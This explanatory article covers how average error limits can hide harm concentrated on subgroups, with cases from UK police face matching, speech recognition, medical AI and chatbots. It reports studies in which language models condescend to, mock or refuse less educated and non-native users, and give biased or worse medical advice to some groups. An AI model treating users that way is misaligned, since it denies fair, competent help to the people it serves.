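# Setting tolerable error rates when a model's mistakes fall unevenly across people

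## How can a low average error rate hide heavy harm to a few?

Organisations use AI systems to make or guide many similar decisions, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, whether a patient needs a test, or whether a chatbot should answer a question. Every such system makes some mistakes, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. Often they set a single limit for everyone, such as "no more than 1% of decisions wrong". A system can meet such a limit even when most of its mistakes affect a small group of people or occur in one rare kind of situation. This is possible for any system judged by its average performance.

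### Rates, tolerances and budgets

An *error rate* is the number of mistakes divided by the number of cases in which a mistake was possible. An *error tolerance* is the highest rate of a specific kind of error that someone responsible has decided to accept. The kind must be specified because a yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a case that the system flags but should have left alone, and a *false negative* is a case that it misses but should have flagged. The *false positive rate* is the number of false positives divided by the number of cases that should have been left alone, and the *false negative rate* is the number of false negatives divided by the number of cases that should have been flagged.

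How much each of them adds to the overall error rate depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the predicted condition is in a group:

overall error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When a condition is rare, errors on the people who have it add little to the average error rate, however badly the system does on them. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk. Likewise, if 1% of patients have a disease, a test that never flags anyone has an error rate of 1%, and all of its errors are on sick patients.

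An *error budget* is the total number or share of errors allowed over a period. The term comes from site reliability engineering, the branch of software engineering that keeps large online services running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a daily target of answering 99.99% of them, which allows 250 failures that day. Another service has a quarterly target of 99.999%, so its budget is a failure rate of 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions while some budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop for a time and the team works on testing and resilience.

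Google acknowledges that a simple count of failures ignores differences between them. A failed sign-up by a new user matters more than a failed automatic check for new email, and a low, constant rate of failures can produce the same total as one complete outage but affect the business very differently. Google still argues that the success rate over all requests is a reasonable approximation in many cases. That is easier to accept for server faults, which tend to hit whoever happens to be connected, than for a trained model's errors, which depend on the input and therefore on who the person is and what they ask for. The 250 permitted failures might be spread across 250 people who each have to reload a page, or concentrated on a handful of people who can never use the service.

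### The overall rate as a weighted average

A *subgroup* is a part of the people or situations a system meets, defined by one or more attributes. Suppose that subgroups 1 to n cover all cases without overlapping, that subgroup i makes up a share sᵢ of the cases, and that its error rate is rᵢ. Then the overall rate R is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

None of these terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any subgroup with share s and rate r, s × r ≤ R, and therefore

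r ≤ R/s

When a subgroup makes up a share s of all cases, an overall error limit of R allows it an error rate as high as R/s if all the errors fall on that subgroup. Under a 1% limit, a subgroup with 10% of the cases could have an error rate of 10%, and one with 2% of the cases could have a rate of 50%. If a subgroup has 1% of the cases or fewer, the system could get all of them wrong and still comply.

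Less extreme splits are bad enough. Take an invented system that makes one decision for each of a million users and has an overall error rate of 1%:

| | Users | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small subgroup | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | about 0.4% | 4,000 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The small subgroup has 2% of the users and 60% of the errors, and each of its members faces roughly 73 times the risk of a user outside it. Most users would experience a lower error rate than the official figure. The average can also improve while the subgroup's error rate rises. If an update halves the majority's rate to 0.2% and raises the subgroup's from 30% to 35%, the overall rate drops to about 0.9%, and a team that tracks only the overall rate will count the update as progress.

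The share s in the formula must be the subgroup's share of the cases over which the error rate is calculated. For an overall false positive rate, s is the subgroup's share of the actual negatives, which differs from its share of the population if base rates differ. For an error rate per request, s is its share of requests. If that overall rate is 1%, a subgroup with 2% of the users but only 1% of the requests could have an error rate as high as 100%, rather than 50%. An average over requests therefore gives the least protection to people who rarely use the system, perhaps because it works badly for them.

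In a test, s is the subgroup's share of the test data, which may be even smaller than its share of users. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate on this test. If the 20,000 users in the invented example made up only 0.5% of the test data, the measured overall error rate would be about 0.56%, a little over half the true rate. Barocas and colleagues discuss a remedy called *disaggregated evaluation*, measuring a system's performance separately for each subgroup. An evaluator can then look at the *worst-group error*, which is the highest error rate of any subgroup, or at a measure such as conditional value at risk, which is the average risk among the worst-off x% of people, for a stated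 x.

### Errors per decision and errors per person

Most error rates are calculated per decision, but one person can face many decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions a year about each person and gets 1% of all decisions wrong. If errors are independent and every decision has the same 1% chance of being wrong, about 37% of people (0.99^100) get through the year without an error. The other 63% experience at least one, but few experience many. About 18% of people have exactly two errors, about 8% have three or more, and fewer than one in a million have ten.

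If the errors are instead persistent, because something stable about a person, such as an accent or an unusual name, triggers the mistake every time, the same 1% of people get an error on all 100 of their decisions and the other 99% get none. The total number of errors is the same in both cases, and the error rate per decision is still 1%. The cases differ in *individual risk*, the chance of error for a person or situation of a given description. Everyone's risk on each decision is 1% when errors are independent, but when errors are persistent it is 100% for a few people and zero for the rest. A developer cannot tell these cases apart unless its records link decisions to the people they concern.

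Most real systems will fall somewhere in between. If the million users in the earlier example each faced 100 decisions a year, with errors independent within each subgroup, each member of the small subgroup would average 30 errors a year, while about two-thirds of the other users would have none.

Whether the persistent pattern is worse depends on how harm adds up. A hundred brief delays for one person may be no worse than one brief delay for each of a hundred people. But repeated errors are often worse for one person, either because the first few are easy to put right and the later ones are not, or because the person needs only one success. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three firms hiring from the same ten great candidates. Each firm wrongly rejects two of them, a false negative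 rate of 20%. If all three firms reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no two firms reject the same person, every candidate still has offers.

Toups and colleagues tested which pattern is closer to reality using outputs collected between 2020 and 2022 from commercial systems by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. The outputs covered eleven standard datasets of text, images and speech. On one dataset of spoken commands, the three available systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Across all eleven datasets, joint failure was more common than independence would predict, and its rate was often about half the best single system's error rate.

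When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its gains came on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those on which it could have improved. The study counts recordings, pictures and texts, so it cannot show how often the systems failed the same person, and the systems are several years old. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that someone badly served by one product can simply switch to another.

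### Where the threshold comes from

Many systems first produce a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and then act or raise a flag if the score is above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. So the tolerance set for one kind of error limits how far the other can be reduced. British police forces faced this trade-off when they raised the threshold of a face-matching system.

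Decision theory gives a rule for where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Holding back has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

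If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a system should act when the probability of a positive case is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the system should act in many cases that will probably turn out to be negative. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The harm from an error can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, and it can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment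 if it is above about 4%. As a result, honest customers who make large purchases will be wrongly refused more often than those who make small ones.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a more general formula that includes the benefits of correct decisions, and list conditions under which a single threshold may not be the best policy. An error may harm some people more than others, the decision-maker may be averse to risk or lack the resources to act in every case that deserves it, and a decision about one person may affect others. The first condition is the most relevant to uneven errors. The rule adds up expected harm one decision at a time, so a person's hundredth wrongful refusal counts as much as somebody else's first, unless whoever assigns values to the harms values them differently.

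### Why one threshold divides the errors unevenly

Applying the same threshold to everyone does not give everyone the same chance of each kind of error. In two invented groups of 1,000 people, each person has either a 2% or a 20% risk of some condition. The system scores every person's risk exactly right and flags anyone above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 2% risk | 800 | 500 |
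| People at 20% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Base rate | 5.6% | 11% |
| Healthy people flagged | 160 of 944 | 400 of 890 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 45% |
| Cases missed | 16 of 56 | 10 of 110 |
| False negative rate | 29% | 9% |

Two people with the same risk get the same treatment regardless of group. Yet a healthy member of B is more than twice as likely as a healthy member of A to get a false alarm, and a sick member of A is about three times as likely as a sick member of B to be missed. The groups differ in how many of their members fall on each side of the threshold, which is enough to produce both gaps.

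A single threshold also produces unequal error rates in real data. An expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) applies the cost rule to diabetes screening. If the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the burden of the blood test, in money and inconvenience, doctors should test anyone with at least a 2% chance of having the disease. The worked example uses a recommended threshold of 1.5% and estimates risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey sample of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes affects 11% of the Asian Americans in the sample and 9% of the White Americans. At the 1.5% threshold, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Both rates are high because a needless blood test does little harm compared with a missed case, and they differ because risk is distributed differently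 in the two groups.

A model's poor scores can also divide errors unevenly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeat the exercise with a model that leaves race out. Asian patients have more diabetes than White patients of the same age and body mass index, so this model underestimates their risk and overestimates that of White patients. A score of 1.5%, the model's threshold, corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. The model lacks *calibration within groups*, which requires that people given the same score turn out positive at the same rate in every group. Better scores would fix this, but they would not in general remove the gap that comes from different spreads of risk.

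The people harmed by a threshold may have nothing in common except what they use a system for. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 runs behind safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for dangerous help and divert them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false positives among people with legitimate biology questions, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, and that this let it offer the model to users in other fields. The decision follows the cost rule, with one kind of error considered far more harmful than the other, and the false alarms fell on one kind of user. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it continued to bar dual-use work such as virology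 and toxicology. A false positive rate for biology questions alone would show a change of that size immediately, while the change in a rate for all of the model's traffic would depend on what share of the questions concern biology.

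## What happened when British police tightened a face-matching threshold?

British police investigating a crime often have a picture of someone they cannot name. These pictures come from security cameras, phones and social media, and officers compare them with photos of known people in the Police National Database, according to a briefing from POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Software from the company Cognitec scores the stored photos for their resemblance to the picture and lists the closest candidates. An operator checks the list and passes matches to the investigating officers. Police can also set a threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs to appear on the list. In 2024 police chiefs raised this threshold because false matches were more common in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They reversed the decision a month later.

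### The laboratory test

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how it searched for photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, in a reference database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the images were real custody photos, and the database had equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). It contained another photo of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

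Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the right person is not in the database. A threshold removes many of these false matches but also some correct ones. In the table below, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a candidate above the threshold. The correct match rate is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person.

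| Threshold | False positives, all | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men | Correct matches, all | Correct matches, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system would meet an overall tolerance of 3%, even though one in ten searches for an absent Black woman returned a wrong face. Black women made up 15% of the recruits. If the laboratory ran about the same number of searches for each recruit, Black women accounted for more than half of the false positives. Figures for ethnicity alone would have hidden this, because the 5.5% rate for Black people combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those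 over 41 (0.1%).

When the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between Black and white women grew as a ratio but shrank in percentage points. At 0.7, 71.6% of searches for Black women produced false matches, compared with 14.9% for white women, a ratio of about five and a difference of 57 points. At 0.8, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, a ratio of about a hundred and a difference of 10 points. Both groups had far fewer false matches at 0.8, though anyone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the tighter threshold had made things worse. The ratio at 0.8 is also imprecise because the figure for white women is based on very few false matches.

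At a threshold of 0.9 there are no false positives, but the misses mainly affect different people than the false positives did. The software missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, about 10% of the white men and 1% of the Asian men. A miss does little harm to a suspect, but it can leave a crime unsolved. The government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) notes that police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

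On the test images, a threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise because it removes nearly all the false positives and keeps 97.4% of the correct matches. The National Physical Laboratory judged that the remaining differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, so the rates may still differ.

Real searches are harder than the test. Stills from security cameras are often not as good as the recruits' photos, which were generally of good quality. The Police National Database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, so each search has more chances of finding a lookalike. At the same threshold, police could therefore get more misses and more false matches than the laboratory found.

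### Who bears the risk of a false match

The table gives rates by the demographic group of the person searched for, but a false match harms someone in the database who looks similar and may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so false matches in searches for Black women mainly put other Black women at risk.

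A person's risk of a false match therefore depends on both the algorithm and how often police search for people who look like them. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched for each group equally often, 34% of searches for people not in the database would return a candidate. The top candidate would be a Black woman in 37% of those cases and a white man in 4%. If police searched for each group in proportion to arrests, 13% of these searches would return a candidate, and the top one would be a Black woman in 9% of cases and a white man in 29%.

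Out of every 1,000 such searches, the number that wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list fell from about 126 to about 12, while the number that wrongly put a white man there rose from about 14 to about 38. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

The bias still matters under the second assumption. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures, so they would top the false lists about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest. Asian men make up 7% of the arrests but would top 27% of the lists, while white men make up 69% and would top 29%. The estimate also assumes that the real database has equal numbers from each group, as the test database did, which is unlikely.

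### The higher threshold and its reversal

Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the decision in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

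The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. It also described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and recorded complaints from forces that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The police had a legitimate concern, because a correct match can identify a violent offender whom officers would not otherwise find.

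The strength of this argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which cannot be worked out from the two percentages alone. The laboratory's results allow a rough calculation. If real searches behaved like the test searches and the new threshold was no higher than 0.9, the software would still have found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database. Since only 14% of searches produced a potential match, at most about 15% of searches (14 ÷ 0.919) can have been for people in the database. Before the change, 56% of searches produced a potential match. At least about 41 of those 56 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters, would therefore have been searches that returned only wrong people.

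This probably overstates the share of wrong leads. Poor images lower the scores of correct matches, so a higher threshold would discard more of them in real investigations than in the test. The laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Forces could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed and counting how many were correct.

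Wilding and Boffey quote Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, who asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also objected that false matches use up police time. Officers have to investigate the wrong leads too, which counts against treating every extra lead as a benefit.

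Outside bodies learned of the bias late. Home Office ministers first heard in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not hear until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing because the regulator was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

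Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the police setting is in that range, about a tenth or more of searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a false match, even with good photos.

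### Can human review catch the errors?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software only makes suggestions. It told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. The ministry's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* adds that the police are confident their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. If reviewers reject nearly every wrong candidate, a high false positive rate mostly wastes their time. The laboratory did not test whether reviewers catch these errors, because its study covered only the algorithm.

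By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That doesn't show that nobody was harmed, because being questioned as a suspect is itself a harm, and nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The APCC, the association of commissioners who oversee police forces, called the problem "a concerning in-built bias". DIGIT reports that it also said the absence of any known harm to an individual was "more by luck than design".

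The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its findings on these searches in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold change. At 74%, officers had to check the candidates from about 216,000 searches in one year.

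The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. This weakens the claim that review makes the threshold unimportant, although it does not show how often review fails. They also found that forces did not always record their searches. Without a record, someone can become a suspect with no trace of the reason, and nobody can later count such cases. The lack of reported harm may therefore be partly due to poor records.

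Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted, so some people were exposed to false matches only because their photo was still in the database. The data regulator found similar weaknesses. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists training, record-keeping, image retention and bias checks among the areas the regulator wanted improved.

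### The replacement algorithm

A better algorithm could reduce false matches without losing correct ones. The Home Office has bought one from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same recruits' photos. Idemia's scores use a different scale, on which no wrong candidate scored above 3051 and no correct one below 3981. At any threshold between those values, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned nobody in the searches for absent people, so error rates did not differ between groups.

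Outside that range, Idemia's software shows differences between groups, but they are smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold that gives 2% false positives overall, Idemia's false positive rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.9% for white men. Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.0% at a threshold that gives 2.7% overall. At a much stricter threshold, which loses 5% of correct matches overall, Idemia's software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

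The laboratory calls a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people concerned. Idemia's algorithm meets the first criterion on these photos. It may not do so in police use, because poor images could bring the scores of correct and wrong candidates closer together, and a larger database would contain more lookalikes.

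Comparing only three broad ethnic groups can also hide larger gaps. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, in which the system that performed best overall as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among women from West Africa older than 65 as among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50.

The Home Office expected the new algorithm to come into use in 2026, after further testing. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* describes the national matching service that is to use it as still under development.

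### The planned law

Public bodies in Britain must already consider how their policies affect different groups, a duty the Court of Appeal applied to police facial recognition in the Bridges case of 2020. The government now wants more specific rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, sets out the government's plan to legislate on the use of facial recognition and similar technologies by the police and other public bodies. The law would give the organisations that use them specific powers and obligations. It would also create an independent oversight body to take over and expand the work of the existing ones, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

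Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of what they consider the minimum human rights protections. The government's response sets out only high-level proposals. Police chiefs changed the threshold twice in 2024 without telling the public. To prevent a repeat, the new body's standards would have to cover the choice of threshold and the resulting error rates for each group.

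## How unevenly do errors fall in medicine, speech recognition and chatbots?

Researchers have found errors concentrated on particular groups in many uses of AI besides police face matching. An early and influential example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that classify people as male or female from a photo. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the same companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 2% and 17%. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Companies could evidently narrow the gap quickly, but researchers had already publicly tested the ones that did.

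Later studies cover systems that transcribe speech, read medical images and give advice. Some measure how often a system is wrong for each group. Others show only that its output changes when the described patient's identity or writing style changes. This is weaker evidence of harm because it doesn't show which output was wrong.

### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than a fifth of the Black speakers' recordings produced unusable transcripts, with a word error rate of at least 50%, compared with fewer than 2% of the white speakers' recordings.

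Companies have since replaced those systems, but newer ones can fail in a different way, by inventing whole phrases that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and another group of colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases, and 38% of these phrases were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented phrases occurred in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap is small, but an invented sentence in a medical record could do a lot of damage, and the word error rate counts it as just a few extra words.

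### Medical images and risk scores

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images not used in training. The table converts some of their results into error rates.

| | Images | Overall error rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
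|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,281 | 13% | 53% | 6% |
| Aged up to 60 | 10,032 | 9% | 49% | 5% |
| Aged over 60 | 12,229 | 16% | 55% | 8% |
| White patients | 12,635 | 13% | 57% | 6% |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 17% | 40% | 11% |
| X-rayed from back to front | 2,960 | 11% | 41% | 7% |
| X-rayed from front to back | 16,032 | 13% | 54% | 6% |

The model missed more than half of the enlarged hearts, yet its overall error rate was only 13% because most of the images showed hearts of normal size. The overall rate can also mislead about which group the model serves worse. It was higher for Black patients than for white patients, but the model missed a smaller share of Black patients' enlarged hearts and gave them more false alarms. If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the model's errors were worse for white patients. The miss rate for Black patients is uncertain by about six percentage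 points either way because the test included few of their images.

The direction of the X-ray made almost as much difference to the false negative rate as race did. A front-to-back image magnifies the heart, which makes real enlargement harder to judge, so radiologists prefer back-to-front images for this purpose. Men and women had nearly the same error rates. When Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to group the images, the gaps between groups were much larger than those by race, sex or X-ray direction.

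Hospitals checking a product for such gaps will often find nothing published. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age groups.

The choice of model can also affect which patients get unreliable predictions. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, trained two common types of model on the same 39,046 intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital. He then used about 50,000 other admissions to compare how well the models ranked patients by risk within 158 subgroups. In nine subgroups, the models differed by more than a minimum set in advance, with the strongest evidence for patients with heart conditions. One model was clearly worse overall,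 so a hospital choosing between two equally good ones might see smaller differences.

### Medical advice from chatbots

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models,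 found similar effects of sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and one model suggested that women needed less pain medication.

When the clinical facts are identical, two different recommendations cannot both be best, unless the patient's identity is medically relevant. But comparing versions of a case does not show which recommendation is wrong. If a model sends homeless patients for urgent care more often, they may be getting unnecessary treatment, or everyone else may be getting too little. Researchers need a standard of correct advice to turn such differences into error rates.

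*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's consumer health service performs triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. In January 2026, the service answered 1,248 prompts based on 39 scenarios that varied by race, sex and other details. Three physicians had classified each case using clinical guidelines. In the 480 responses to cases with a single correct answer, the service recommended more urgent care than needed 25% of the time and less urgent care than needed 9% of the time.

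Most of the dangerous errors came from one situation, a worsening asthma attack. It accounted for about 7% of all responses (32 of 480) but 65% of those in which the service recommended too little urgency (28 of 43). The service told most of these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. It also recommended too little urgency for a diabetic emergency in 5 of 32 responses, but never did so for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta, across 128 responses.

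Race and sex had no clear effect on errors. Among urgent cases, the service recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the figures for women and men were the same. The test could easily have missed a real difference. After adjusting for the mix of cases, the odds of an error for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to over seven times those for white patients.

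Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared how well five language models and ten physicians judged whether a patient could manage at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. They took the majority verdict of three physicians on the original description as the correct answer. They rewrote the cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more anxious or more colourful. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians at 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, which more than doubled its error rate, and lowered Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9 points.

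A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. This comparison favors the physicians, because it leaves out the cases where their verdict changed. The models' losses still suggest that a patient who writes emotionally may get worse advice than one who writes calmly. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. All five models are now fairly old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

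### Answers for weaker writers

Chatbots could be especially useful to people who struggle with English or have had little schooling, but several studies suggest that these people get worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models tested were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users nearly 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking in 44% of cases.

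Few people give a chatbot their biography, and the invented biographies were often exaggerated. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that chatbots with a memory feature store similar details about their users.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how the quality of a request's writing affects a chatbot's answer. They took real requests for writing help that Chinese users had sent to chatbots, and had a language model translate each into several English versions. The versions varied in the quality of their content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, each on a four-point scale. They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 models and had another model grade the answers out of five.

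The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But a one-point improvement in one aspect of the request went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is the same all along the scale, improving the most influential aspect from the worst level to the best would add about 0.4 points to the answer's score, about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

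These numbers are rough because the grading model's scores correlated only moderately with human graders' scores (0.55), and a machine's imitation of weak English may differ from what learners write. The study also covers only the first answer. Users can ask again, but those who need more attempts than fluent writers lose time.

Accuracy scores do not measure every way a model can serve someone badly. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, found that language models gave harder-to-read medical advice to Indigenous and intersex patients. Answers can also be so simplified that they leave out what the patient needs to know. *MIRA* (2026), a set of test questions in two languages, checks whether models give such answers to people whose wording suggests limited health knowledge.

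### Rare conversations with high stakes

Some errors matter greatly even though they affect a tiny share of a product's use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of heavy emotional dependence on the chatbot. Platformer, which converted those shares into numbers of people, reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

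| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the share of messages in the first row also includes those with less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT mishandled all the messages counted in that share, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. A 1% limit on the overall error rate would therefore give suicidal users almost no protection.

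The estimates are uncertain because it is hard to detect something so rare. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figures also cover only a single week. The number of people over a year is far higher if different people are in crisis each week. If the same people keep returning, each risks getting a bad answer many times.

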